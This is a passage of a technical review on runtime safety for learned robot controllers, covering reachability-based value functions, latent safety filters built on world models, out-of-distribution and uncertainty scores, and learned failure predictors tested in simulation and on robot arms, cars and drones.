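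Chen and colleagues' λ-Reachability uses the worst margin over the next *n* steps of the recording in place of the equation's single step, where *n* varies at random and averages 100 in their main setting. They tested it on a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, by predicting whether the robot's existing control policy would keep it safe after a disturbance. In three simulated tasks, the one-step discounted method missed 49% to 60% of the states that led to failure, classing them as safe, while λ-Reachability missed 0.2% to 6.5%. On the real robot, the one-step method missed 45% and λ-Reachability 20% when people pushed it, and 72% and 31% when they threw balls at it.

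The researchers blame slow learning, because each one-step update passes a warning back by only one time step. Their tests don't fully separate this from the discount's optimism. When they cut the look-ahead to one step, the results were as bad as the older method's. But their equation leaves out the estimated future value with a small probability, so with a one-step look-ahead it becomes the discounted equation with γ = 0.99. The experiment also uses one fixed policy, so it measures errors in estimating that policy's recoverable set, not the unsafe set.

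Removing the discount does not by itself make a learned boundary cautious. Several methods train a network to satisfy the continuous-time equation directly over a fixed horizon. Jang and Xiao prove that, without disturbances, a continuous function that satisfies this equation almost everywhere and starts from the correct margin is never below the true value and may be above it. The overestimate comes from the points where the equation does not hold, which lie on sharp creases in the function, such as the line where passing an obstacle on the left is exactly as good as passing it on the right.

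They therefore approach the true value from below. Their learned function *W* should meet two conditions:

- *W* never exceeds the margin.
- Wherever *W* is zero or more, some action keeps it from falling.

If an agent starts with *W* ≥ 0 and keeps taking that action, *W* never drops below zero. The margin is at least as high as *W*, so the agent stays out of the failure set for the whole horizon. The form of the network's output keeps *W* from exceeding the margin, apart from some smoothing. Training penalizes violations of the other condition and otherwise pushes *W* as high as possible, so most remaining errors should be false alarms.

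Jang and Xiao compared their method with six others on a simulated car in nine obstacle settings. Their method was the only one with no misses and no collisions, and it still recognized 97% to 99.9% of the truly safe states. With the other methods, the car collided in 0.6% to 15% of runs in each method's worst setting. A simulated quadrotor with ten state variables collided in at most 0.16% of runs with the new method, but among dense obstacles the method recognized only 79% of a reference set of safe states. The method has no formal guarantee, and it failed in some scenes with more than six obstacles near the car. It also requires the machine's equations of motion and a list of obstacles, so it doesn't apply directly to a candy bag seen through a camera.

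### Verifying a learned value function

A learned value can be used to prove that states are safe or doomed if its residual is bounded. Over a fixed number of steps without a discount, the errors add up, so a residual of at most 0.001 allows an error of at most 0.1 after 100 steps. States valued above 0.1 are then certainly safe for those 100 steps, states valued below −0.1 are certainly doomed, and the rest remain undecided. Bounding the residual is difficult because the bound must hold in every state, and training checks only a sample.

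*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) establishes such a bound for networks that solve the continuous-time equation, and derives one set that is certainly too small and another that is certainly too large. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) computes lower and upper bounds on the value itself. These bounds account for the error between grid points, but the method still needs the grid. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) checks whether a trained network is consistent with the equation, then trains it further on any counterexamples.

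Researchers can also verify that the agent can get to safety from where it is. Li and colleagues' method certifies that every state in a small region can reach the target despite the worst disturbance within set limits. It can run during operation, and they tested it on small racing drones with 12 state variables in all. *From Global to Local* (2026), which verifies learned values in several tiers, simulates 30 steps from each of 468 vehicle positions in a single batch. A successful simulated escape is evidence of safety even if the learned value is wrong, so testing the recovery accomplishes much of the monitoring.

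These methods need equations of motion or a trusted simulator. Applied to a learned world model, they could at most prove that the filter is correct for that model, which may differ from the real system. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) similarly notes that residuals may be small only because the value function agrees with a wrong model.

### From racing cars to latent safety filters

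SAGE, a filter for simulated racing cars, was an early attempt at reachability analysis from camera images. Chen, Francis and colleagues trained SAGE's value function on the car's camera view and speed, using the distance to the edge of the road as the margin (*Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision*, 2021).

They also tried the discounted reachability equation on two small problems with known answers. The equation separated safe from unsafe states almost perfectly, while the one behind SQRL's safety critic did reasonably well on one problem and poorly on the other. But the reachability version was trained on distances and the critic on yes-or-no labels. Both assumed that the safest action would be taken next, so they would have been equivalent if the distances had been replaced with margins of 1 and −1. The extra information in the distances therefore probably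 explains most of the difference.

In the racing experiments, one recovery clearly failed. The filter took its value function and recovery from a simple model of the car's motion, and the recovery was to brake fully while steering toward the center of the track. Early in training, this raised the share of a lap the car completed from about 5% to nearly 80%, at less than 10 km/h. As the task policy learned to drive faster, the supposedly optimal maneuver made the car lose traction and spin. The model overrated one particular action, and the argument about ranking doesn't cover that kind of error. SAGE learned its recovery from experience and brought the car back more smoothly.

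SAGE still needed a distance, but the latent safety filters of Nakamura and colleagues need only recordings and labels for visible failures. The researchers train a world model and a failure classifier, then freeze the world model and solve the discounted equation inside it. They encode a recorded image, let the recovery policy act in the world model's predictions, and use the classifier's score of each predicted latent state as the margin. The value function and the recovery policy improve together, without any robot motion or demonstrated recoveries. In operation, the world model predicts the state that the proposed action will lead to, and the recovery policy takes over if that state's value is too low.

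They trained the simulated car on 2,000 runs of random driving. The car moves at 1 m/s and can go straight or turn left or right. To keep predictions from drifting away from anything in the recordings, the researchers cut each imagined run off after 25 steps. For comparison, they trained a second filter on the car's true position and heading, and computed the exact answer on a grid:

| | Camera images | True state |
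|---|---|---|
| F1 score of the monitor | 0.984 | 0.987 |
| Unsafe states missed | 1.4% | 5.0% |
| Safe states refused | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| Starting points from which the recovery worked | 240 of 250 | 246 of 250 |

The F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect monitor, combines the share of accepted states that are safe with the share of safe states that the monitor accepts. Using images instead of the true state lowered neither share much. The score does not show that the monitor given the true state missed more dangers than the one using images. The results also show that a monitor can be accurate even when the worst-case bound is useless, as it is for γ = 0.9999, at least on a problem with three state variables and thorough data.

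The equation also explains why the version trained without right turns raised extra false alarms. Removing an action can lower the maximum over actions, and therefore *V*, but can never raise it. Those alarms would be correct for a car that can't turn right.

The block-lifting task had no exact solution to compare with, so the researchers counted outcomes from 50 starting positions. Without a filter, the task policy toppled a red block in 36% of runs and lifted the green block safely in the rest. The filter reduced the failures to 20%, and every other run ended in a safe lift. The filter was also much less sensitive to its alarm threshold than SQRL's critic, which was trained in the same world model. The counts don't show whether the filter's remaining failures came from late alarms or poor recoveries.

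The filter first ran on the real robot arm while a person steered the arm by remote control. It blocked a sharp upward pull on the closed end of the candy bag, slowed sideways swings, and did not intervene when the person lifted the bag by its open end. It then ran with two learned policies. The weaker one had learned to lift the bag by its closed end, from demonstrations in which the researchers had secretly sealed the opening. In 15 runs without the filter, this policy spilled candy 11 times, often losing most of the bag. With the filter it spilled 4 times, and 3 of those spills were a single Skittle. The filter did not hinder the better policy, which dropped one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without it.

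In 1,000 of the 1,300 recorded runs used to build this filter, the arm moved at random. In another 150, a person lifted the bag safely, and in the remaining 150, a person spilled the candy. Nakamura and colleagues needed some spills in the data because the filter can protect only against outcomes its world model can predict.

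## Detecting unfamiliar situations

Spilled candy is easy to record, so Nakamura and colleagues could train their filter on examples of failure. But engineers won't make a car hit a pedestrian to collect data, and they can't list every way a tower of blocks might fall. When they have no recorded failures, they can instead treat any input unlike their recordings as dangerous. Researchers call such an input *out-of-distribution*.

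*Anytime online novelty and change detection for mobile robots* argues that a robot has to notice a possible hazard before it fails, because damage to the robot or its surroundings can cost so much that even rare failures are unacceptable. The robot can check whether its sensor readings differ from earlier ones. If they do, it can avoid the place or stop and ask a person for help.

*Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (Richter and Roy, 2017) describes a robot that steered by camera using a deep neural network, while a second network checked whether each image was novel. In familiar kinds of places, the robot followed the first network and drove 50% faster than a cautious baseline. In novel places, it went back to the baseline, which let it safely collect images for further training. The baseline served as the recovery and existed before any learning, so the new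 part was the novelty check.

### How to score unfamiliarity

Richter and Roy's second network was an *autoencoder*, which compresses an image *x* into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from that list as *x̂*. The usual novelty score is the reconstruction error, the average of (*x* − *x̂*)² over all pixels. Training makes this error small for the recorded images, but the compression tends to fit other kinds of images less well. *Evaluating the Use of Reconstruction Error for Novelty Localization* (2021) reports that Richter and Roy set the alarm threshold at a high percentile of the errors on the training images. At the 99th percentile, for example, 1% of the training images would raise an alarm.

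An autoencoder can accurately rebuild some unfamiliar inputs. Suppose every recording is a point (*x*, *y*) with *x* mostly between −2 and 2 and *y* close to 0, and the autoencoder keeps only *x*. It rebuilds (0, 1) as (0, 0), and the error reveals that the point is novel. But it rebuilds (50, 0) perfectly, although no recording is near it. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) identifies this problem and adds a second measure, the distance between the input's compressed description and the typical ones. The *Mahalanobis distance* measures this in standard deviations, so if *x* has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the point (50, 0) is 50 standard deviations from the mean.

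Reconstruction error also weights every pixel equally, whether it shows the road or the sky. *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* (2019) first identifies which parts of the image influence the driving network, and detects novel driving scenes better than earlier methods.

Another family of scores uses *density*. A model learns how probable each input is, given the recordings, and the monitor flags the improbable ones. The Mahalanobis distance is a simple version, equivalent to assuming that the recordings follow a bell curve.

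A third kind of score is the *disagreement* within an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same recordings from different random starting values. The networks learn to give similar answers in situations with many recordings, but nothing in the training forces them to agree in others. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (2018) describes an early use of model uncertainty, in which a simulated agent recognized novel pedestrians and avoided them more cautiously. Richter and Roy had chosen an autoencoder partly because they doubted that ensembles give accurate estimates for inputs very different from the training data.

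A good disagreement score has to distinguish ignorance from noise. Nobody can predict exactly how a dropped block will bounce, however many drops they have recorded. Suppose two networks each predict a bell curve for a block's next position, with the same standard deviation σ and with centers a distance *m* apart. One score takes the uncertainty of the two predictions combined and subtracts their average individual uncertainty. With a common measure of uncertainty, this gives

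*u* = −ln[(1 + exp(−*m*²/(4σ²)))/2].

When two networks' predictions are centered 2 cm apart, *u* is 0.38 if each network predicts noise of 1 cm, but only 0.03 if each predicts noise of 4 cm. Identical predictions give zero, and predictions very far apart give 0.69, the maximum for two networks.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as unsafe

If someone repaints a wall, the reconstruction error may jump and cause a false alarm, even though the robot is in no more danger than before. Missing a real danger is worse. If a car has driven a road a thousand times in summer and the first ice of winter barely changes the camera image, the novelty score stays low. But if the tires can slow the car at only 1 m/s² on ice, stopping from 20 m/s takes 210 m instead of 35 m.

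Training on recorded failures causes a related problem. If the training data includes 150 recordings of spilled candy, spills are no longer novel, so a new spill gets a low novelty score and isn't flagged. Training only on safe recordings avoids this, but then the score has to separate spills from every harmless novelty without examples of either.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, by Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, contains a small example of the mismatch. In one of their simulations, a car had to avoid an obstacle in the middle of a square region. The car was safe if it left the square, but the recordings did not cover the area outside, and the novelty score there was high. The researchers therefore used the car's true position to switch the score off outside the square. This correction requires already knowing which unfamiliar places are safe.

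### Do these scores answer the wrong question?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) objects more broadly that many detectors reuse a network trained to sort images into known classes, and such a network learns only what distinguishes those classes. A network that has learned to separate cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane as one of them, because its training didn't require it to represent what makes an airplane different.

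Some detectors measure how far an image's features inside the network are from those of the training images. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs, whose features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats. A detector using the Mahalanobis distance ranked a random dog as stranger than a random familiar image only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Better features reduce these errors only slowly. Even with the largest network they tested, a classifier trained on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images made ranking errors more than 5% of the time on a difficult benchmark, and no detector that uses the same features can be expected to do much better.

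When the features do contain the difference, detection still depends on identifying which of them matter. Choosing the most useful directions improved detection by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the researchers needed the unfamiliar images to choose them. The best directions for one set of unfamiliar images also made detection worse on others.

Other detectors measure how unsure the network is about which label to give. A photograph with several objects can have several correct labels, so the network is unsure about it even though such photographs are common in the training data. The network can also be confident about an image that belongs to none of the classes it was trained on. Across 14 image classifiers, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. A text classifier that judged whether one sentence follows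 from another did worse, accepting over 90% of the examples from each of two other collections. However, one of those collections poses the same task with different sentences, so accepting its examples may not be a mistake.

Li and colleagues apply the same criticism to ensembles. With unlimited familiar data, all the networks in an ensemble would give the same answer, so disagreement between them could no longer reveal unfamiliar inputs. To illustrate this, they trained a classifier that keeps a range of plausible parameters instead of a single best set. It became worse at detecting unfamiliar images as they gave it more familiar data.

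An input's low probability density under the recordings does not make it more likely to have come from another source. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve centered on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centered on 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs assigns −2 and 2 the same density, although 2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar. A random unfamiliar input has a lower density under this model than a random familiar one about 86% of the time. Under a badly wrong model, centered far to the left, larger numbers have lower densities, and the figure rises to 92%. In experiments on real image features, Li and colleagues likewise found that detection improved as they made the density model fit the familiar data less well.

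Showing a network unfamiliar examples during training helps only if the ones it sees later resemble them. A network that learned an extra "other" class from pictures of cups and skyscrapers recognized bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice. Training a network to be unsure about a broad set of outliers improved detection on most benchmarks, but it also cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images, which a useful network should still recognize.

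One recommendation is to decide first whether a system should detect a change or cope with it. A robot that handles a repainted wall correctly is better than one that reports it. For detection, the preferred methods directly estimate the probability that an input comes from a different source.

Even perfect detection of unfamiliar situations would not be enough for a safety monitor. It would flag a repainted wall, and it would accept an icy road if the ice were invisible. A monitor has to determine whether failure will follow, and unfamiliarity matters only as evidence of whether it will.

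This is also the best reason to keep using such scores. A filter with a world model must detect whether the predicted result of an action is reliable, not where an image came from. Disagreement in an ensemble that predicts the next latent state is more direct evidence of this than disagreement in one that predicts labels. It should fall as the recordings come to cover more actions and their results. Li and colleagues' objection still applies if the extra recordings all show the same few situations, because the networks may then agree more everywhere, including where they are all wrong.

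### A world model that imagines an escape

A latent safety filter learns its value function and recovery policy from runs that a world model generates. Seo and colleagues show how this can go wrong, using a simulated car that has to avoid two regions, one of which no car entered in the recorded data. When the world model generated a run into that region, the car in the images jumped to a safe place elsewhere.

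The reachability equation takes the maximum over actions, so a single falsely predicted escape can raise the computed value. If every real escape has a value of −0.5, but one action is wrongly predicted to lead to an escape with a value of 0.6, the computed value is 0.6. The monitor then accepts a state where failure is unavoidable, and the recovery chooses the wrongly predicted action, which leads into the failure.

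Seo and colleagues' filter, UNISafe, makes doubtful predictions count as failures. A separate ensemble of five or ten networks predicts the next latent state, and the disagreement *u* about an imagined step enters the margin of the state it leads to:

new margin = min{ℓ(*z*), κ(ε − *u*)}.

Here ℓ(*z*) is the failure classifier's score, ε is a threshold set by conformal calibration, and κ is a positive scaling factor. With κ = 1 and ε = 0.5, a false escape with a score of 0.6 and a disagreement of 0.9 gets a margin of −0.4. The equation then passes this margin back to earlier states. A state from which every apparent escape is doubtful becomes unsafe, and the recovery policy is trained to favor escapes that the world model can predict. UNISafe can therefore intervene while a familiar way out remains, whereas a plain novelty alarm would go off only on reaching the unfamiliar situation.

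The score has to consider the action as well as the state, because an imagined state after a false escape looks perfectly ordinary. Seo and colleagues demonstrated this with a car whose 1,000 recorded runs contained no failures at all:

| Score | Unsafe states missed | Safe states refused | Runs kept safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of the latent state | 44% | 1% | 64% |
| Density of the latent state and action | 12% | 2% | 77% |
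| Ensemble disagreement (UNISafe) | 5% | 7% | 97% |

In a related experiment, they combined 1,000 careful runs, which never entered the unsafe set, with different numbers of random runs, some of which ended in failure. The table gives the monitor's balanced accuracy, for which guessing scores 0.5:

| Random runs | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier latent filter | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
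| UNISafe | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Disagreement was thus most useful when failures were missing or scarce, and it added nothing once the recordings covered them well.

In the version with 50 random runs, the monitor missed 30% of unsafe states without the disagreement term and 5% with it. Of all the starting points from which the car could be kept safe, the recovery succeeded from 98% without the term and 97% with it. The term helped the recovery only from 181 difficult starts, with the car pointed at the obstacle, where it raised the success rate from 63% to 82%. Thin data therefore weakened the monitor broadly but the recovery mainly near the boundary, where few actions keep the car safe.

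### Pulling out the middle block

Seo and colleagues then simulated a robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. They trained the world model on 3,000 runs of the task policy, both safe and unsafe, and tested each filter from 1,000 random starts:

| Filter | Succeeded safely | Failed | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
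| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Earlier latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained only on successful runs | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe with a density score | 66% | 24% | 10% | 28% |
| UNISafe with disagreement that ignores noise | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe halved the failures of the unfiltered policy and completed more tasks. The score that does not separate ignorance from noise had 18% failures, two points fewer than UNISafe, but left 28% of the tasks unfinished, 20 points more. With 1,000 starts, only the difference in failures could easily be chance. The main benefit of separating ignorance from noise was therefore fewer unnecessary interventions.

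The filter trained only on successful runs comes closest to the original idea of treating everything unfamiliar as dangerous. It failed in 28% of runs, only slightly less often than the earlier latent filter, which had learned from failures but ignored unfamiliarity. In this task, using both recorded failures and disagreement worked better than using either alone.

The team also varied the task policy. With a policy trained to imitate 200 safe runs, the earlier filter raised failures from 44% to 51%, while UNISafe lowered them to 15% but left 28% of tasks unfinished. The team also tried making the task policy itself cautious by subtracting a penalty for disagreement from its reward. That policy failed in 63% of runs on its own and 26% with UNISafe. A large enough reward can outweigh the penalty, but it can't stop a filter from overriding the action.

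On a real robot arm playing Jenga, the researchers replayed 50 sequences of actions that had each collapsed the tower. The tower still fell in 82% of the replays with the earlier filter and in 8% with UNISafe, even though the earlier filter had a more cautious threshold. UNISafe changes both the value function and the recovery, so these results do not show how much each change contributed.

They also tested whether harmless changes would set off the filter. When they changed the color of the target block, disagreement stayed below the threshold and the filter kept working. When they altered the image much more, even the recovery's own actions led to high disagreement, and the system halted so that a person could help. These were individual demonstrations, so they don't establish a false-alarm rate. Halting is more suitable for a stationary arm than for a moving car.

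Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a world model can be wrong about situations that resemble its training data. The separate ensemble may also not reflect the world model's uncertainty.

### Why disagreement can disappear as errors grow

*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested whether disagreement tracks a world model's errors over a long imagined run. It studied the type of world model used in UNISafe and in Dreamer, a widely used family of learning agents. Earlier work had relied on ensembles for models that predict measured positions and speeds. When such a model enters an unfamiliar situation, its predictions usually become unstable and its networks disagree, so the problem is easy to detect.

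The researchers trained agents on four simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged body run, with five training runs for each. They picked starting states with very low or very high disagreement and had the world model predict 50 steps from each. To measure the true error, they performed the same actions in the simulator and compared the resulting body positions with the predicted ones.

Prediction errors grew over the run from both familiar and unfamiliar starts. Disagreement stayed low throughout runs from familiar starts, but in runs from unfamiliar starts it began high and quickly fell to the same low level while the predictions remained wrong. When the world model received a new camera image at every step, its predictions stayed accurate from familiar starts and improved from unfamiliar ones.

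Berger and colleagues attribute this to imagined runs drifting back toward states that were common in training. All the networks have plenty of data on those states, so they agree about what comes next, even though the real body is in a different state. The imagined runs also had higher predicted rewards than the same actions earned in the simulator, perhaps because the common states were those of a well-trained agent. The car that jumped out of the forbidden region looks like an abrupt case of the same drift.

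The evidence for the drift is weaker than the evidence for the growing errors. It comes from two-dimensional plots of the latent states in the best training run for each task, and the researchers call it qualitative. They suspect that the way these world models compress images causes the drift. If so, a better uncertainty score would not remove it.

Disagreement between the networks did still reveal individual doubtful steps. This matters for UNISafe because its value function keeps the lowest margin of the whole run, so if disagreement exceeds the threshold at the step into unfamiliar territory, later agreement cannot cancel it. The filter can still miss a series of small errors that each stay under the threshold, or a first step that every network gets wrong in the same way.

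### A slippery floor that the ensemble does not notice

Cao and Bansal built a case of the second kind. They trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a zone where the car moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. The ensemble had learned from ordinary driving, so its networks agreed on where an ordinary car would go next. UNISafe's disagreement score barely changed when the car entered the zone and stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle. A map of the score showed no noticeable difference between the inside and outside of the zone.

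More networks would not necessarily help, since they would all learn from the same ordinary driving. The evidence of the error comes one step later, when the camera shows that the car has gone farther than predicted. Cao and Bansal measure this *prediction gap* as

*e* = ‖*z* − *ẑ*‖,

the distance between the latent state *z* that the encoder infers from the new image and the latent state *ẑ* that the world model had predicted. The gap rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone.

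Their filter uses recent gaps to decide how far to distrust the next prediction. It draws a ball around the predicted latent state, searches the ball for the state with the lowest safety value, and uses that value in place of the predicted one:

pessimistic value = min *V*(*z*) over all *z* with ‖*z* − *ẑ*‖ ≤ min(*q*, *q*_max).

The radius *q* grows and shrinks with the recent gaps through a rule called adaptive conformal inference. The cap *q*_max, which comes from earlier calibration runs, keeps the search from reaching latent states that correspond to nothing real. At the start, when few gaps are available, the filter sets *q* to *q*_max.

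For the car braking on a dry road at 20 m/s, the safety value is the distance to the obstacle minus 35 m. If the model predicts a distance of 40 m, the value is 5. If recent predictions have been off by up to 2 m, the obstacle could be as close as 38 m, so the pessimistic value is 3. If they have been off by up to 6 m, the pessimistic value is −1 and the recovery takes over.

A latent state has hundreds of dimensions, so the filter cannot try every point in the ball. It moves step by step in the direction that lowers *V* fastest, and returns to the edge of the ball whenever it steps outside. This search needs a slope, so it would make little progress on the plateaus that yes-or-no labels tend to produce. Cao and Bansal trained their margin with the smoothing method from *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*.

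In the slippery zone, the larger radius lowered the value early enough for the recovery to steer the car away. The earlier latent filter, UNISafe, and a third filter called ACoFi all let the car crash. ACoFi adjusts its alarm threshold using the value function's residual, which can stay small even when the world model is wrong.

### The vase and the tomato

Cao and Bansal next simulated a robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. In an example run with the ordinary world model, the earlier latent filter intervened only after the vase had tipped too far to save. The pessimistic filter intervened sooner, and the arm finished the task. This filter's search had found a latent state in which the vase was toppling, as the researchers could see when they turned that state back into an image.

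Over many runs with the ordinary world model, the pessimistic filter had the fewest failures and completed about as many tasks as the others. The researchers then made the world model worse by either changing the length of its time steps or feeding it old camera images. With the worse model, the pessimistic filter completed the most tasks, but UNISafe had the fewest failures. UNISafe left many tasks unfinished because its disagreement score, which had been too low on the slippery floor, now crossed its threshold too often for the arm to work.

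The pessimistic filter also left more tasks unfinished than before. Cao and Bansal attribute this to the task policy, which had never learned to resume after an intervention. They add that an unfinished task can be retried but a broken vase can't be repaired.

In the hardware test, a robot arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a trash can, and a tomato that landed outside counted as a failure. The team replayed 20 failed and 20 successful runs with each of four filters in each of three conditions, for 480 runs in total. In ordinary conditions, every filter prevented many of the original failures. When the replayed motion suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, the earlier latent filter and ACoFi prevented few failures. UNISafe and the pessimistic filter did well because the jerk was unlike anything in the recordings and could be detected through disagreement.

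The last condition delayed the camera images by ten frames, or two-thirds of a second. Old images of a familiar scene still look familiar, and in the run the researchers examined closely, disagreement stayed below its threshold. The pessimistic filter rescued twice as many runs as the next best. Delayed images produce prediction gaps almost continuously, so this condition favors a method that measures them. The replays also followed fixed sequences of actions, so they couldn't show the stalling that had hampered UNISafe in simulation.

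The pessimistic filter has the same value function and recovery as an ordinary latent filter and differs only in when the recovery takes over. Its advantage over the earlier latent filter is therefore evidence that many of that filter's failures came from late alarms, and that the same recovery could have prevented those failures if it had started sooner.

The search raises computing time to about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 or 18 for the other filters, but this was fast enough for an arm making 15 decisions per second. Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the true latent state falls outside the ball, but they give no formal guarantee of safety. The proof assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, and an intervention can break that assumption if the calibration runs contain no recoveries.

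They also describe the method as reactive, which matters most when an error stays hidden until the recovery begins. The slippery floor changed the car's ordinary motion, so the prediction gap appeared immediately. But a car rolling at a steady speed moves much the same on ice as on dry asphalt, so its predictions stay accurate until it brakes. The car on the wet road, with its monitor set for dry asphalt, would show the first large gap only when it brakes, too late to prevent the crash.

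## Training classifiers to predict failure

A *failure predictor* outputs a score for how likely the current run is to fail. Its input can be what a policy observes, the actions the policy proposes, or the activations inside the policy's network (the numbers it computes on the way to an action). The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Reachability analysis instead identifies the states from which failure is unavoidable, and novelty scores measure how far an agent has strayed from its recordings.

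These predictors estimate what will happen if the agent keeps following its task policy, whereas the unsafe set depends on the best the agent could do. Every policy fails from an unsafe state, so a perfect predictor would flag all of those states, but it would also flag many from which the agent could still avoid failure. For example, a driver who never brakes will hit an obstacle 200 m ahead, although the car could still stop if the driver braked 35 m away. An alarm at 200 m is useful, but it is a false alarm by the standard of the unsafe set, and it doesn't show how long the recovery can wait. Robot studies also tend to count every unfinished task as a failure, so a robot that folds a rope badly counts the same as one that breaks something.

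### Learning from failures or from successes alone

A classifier trained on robot runs labeled as successes or failures learns what separates the two, so it can learn to ignore a repainted wall if the robot often succeeds in front of one. But engineers have to collect failures to train it, and it may not recognize a kind of failure missing from its training data. A detector trained only on successful runs flags departures from them. Like a novelty score, it can catch a failure that nobody foresaw, but it doesn't learn which departures matter.

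The choice also affects what designers can guarantee. With successful runs alone, they can set a conformal threshold that flags at most, say, 5% of similar successful runs. A similar limit on missed failures would require recorded failures, as Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) point out in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* and Agia (2026) in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*.

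### Unfamiliar scenes and undecided policies

FIPER, a detector by Römer and colleagues, learns from successes. It computes two scores to monitor robot policies that imitate human demonstrations. These policies use camera images and readings of the robot's position to generate a short sequence of movements at a time.

To measure how unfamiliar an observation *o* is, the researchers take a network *g* with random, fixed weights and train another network *f* to reproduce its outputs on successful runs. Because *f* is not trained to match *g* on other inputs, the distance ‖*f*(*o*) − *g*(*o*)‖ tends to be large when *o* is new.

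The other score measures whether the policy is undecided. These policies have an element of chance, so FIPER samples many action sequences for the same observation and checks how scattered they are. The standard deviation would be misleading here. Suppose that half of eight samples put the gripper 10 cm to the left of an obstacle and half put it 10 cm to the right. The standard deviation is 10 cm, yet the policy has two clear plans. If the samples instead land at 2 cm intervals from 7 cm left to 7 cm right, the standard deviation is only 4.6 cm, but the policy has no clear plan and some samples run into the obstacle. FIPER therefore sorts the sampled positions into bins and computes the entropy,

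*E* = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

where *p* is the share of samples in each bin. With bins 2 cm wide, the entropy is 0.69 for the two clear plans and 2.08 for the scattered samples.

FIPER sums each score over a sliding window of recent steps and raises an alarm only if both sums are too high. A policy can often handle an unfamiliar scene, and it can hesitate in a run that still succeeds, but the two together are more worrying.

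Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. They provoked failures by changing conditions such as the size of the blocks or the starting position of the rope. FIPER learned from 50 successful runs in each simulated task and 10 in each real one. Its balanced accuracy averaged 0.78, compared with 0.69 for the best of four earlier methods, and ranged from 0.66 for sorting blocks to 0.96 for pushing the chair.

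FIPER caught 91% of failures but also flagged 35% of successful runs. When either score alone could trigger the alarm, it caught nearly every failure but flagged 95% of successes. These figures come from a threshold that the false-alarm guarantee doesn't cover. With the two kinds of threshold it does cover, FIPER flagged only 13% to 16% of successes but missed 28% to 41% of failures. The researchers also chose the window length and the kind of threshold based on results from these same tasks, so the final detector did depend on data from some failed runs.

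### Erratic robots and stalled ones

Agia's thesis describes Sentinel, which uses separate detectors for different types of robot failure. Some failing robots behave erratically, for example by switching back and forth between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. Others move smoothly but make no progress on the task or put an object in the wrong place.

STAC, the detector for erratic behavior, compares successive plans, which overlap in time because the policy replans before it has finished its last plan. STAC samples many plans at each step, measures how much their distribution has changed over the overlap, and adds up the changes over the run. Its threshold comes from successful runs. The other detector is a vision-language model that receives the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. When the researchers gave it only a single image instead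 of the video, it flagged every run.

In a simulated task where two robots close a box, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs under changed conditions. Detectors that measured the unfamiliarity of the images flagged all of those successful runs. STAC, which monitors the policy's behavior instead, raised no alarm in 93% of them and caught 99% of the failures, so it mostly avoided mistaking unfamiliar conditions for unsafe ones.

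On runs where the robots mostly failed to make progress, STAC caught only 44% of failures. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93%, but another 7% of successes were flagged as failures. In 20 runs of a real robot pushing a chair, ten of which failed, STAC caught eight failures, the vision-language model caught nine, and the combination caught all ten with one false alarm.

GPT-4o, one of the vision-language models in these tests, took 14 seconds on average to respond. Agia considers this acceptable because a robot that makes no progress rarely needs immediate intervention. That is reasonable for a robot standing still, but a car heading steadily for a wall also behaves consistently, and 14 seconds would be far too long to wait for a response.

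### Dropped cables and late warnings

Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, monitored a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data center. The robot usually fails by dropping the cable. The detector receives recent images from cameras on both grippers and the robot's position readings and motor commands. An existing encoder compresses the images, and a small world model predicts a bell curve for each number in the next latent state. The failure score is the average width of these curves, which tend to be narrow in situations like those in training.

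The researchers used 83 successful runs to develop the model. They split another 14 successful runs in half, using one half to set the threshold and the other for testing, and repeated this with 32 different splits. On average, the detector caught 95.1% of nine failed runs and passed 87.9% of the successful ones. When they used prediction error as the score instead, it caught 87.5% of the failed runs. They think this is because a prediction can be right by luck, whereas wide curves are a more dependable sign of trouble. The opposite happened on Cao and Bansal's slippery floor, where the model's uncertainty stayed low and only the error revealed the problem.

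With nine failures, small differences mean little. The next best method caught 91.3%, a gap of about a third of one run. A technician steered the robot by remote control, so the test doesn't show how well the detector would work with a learned policy.

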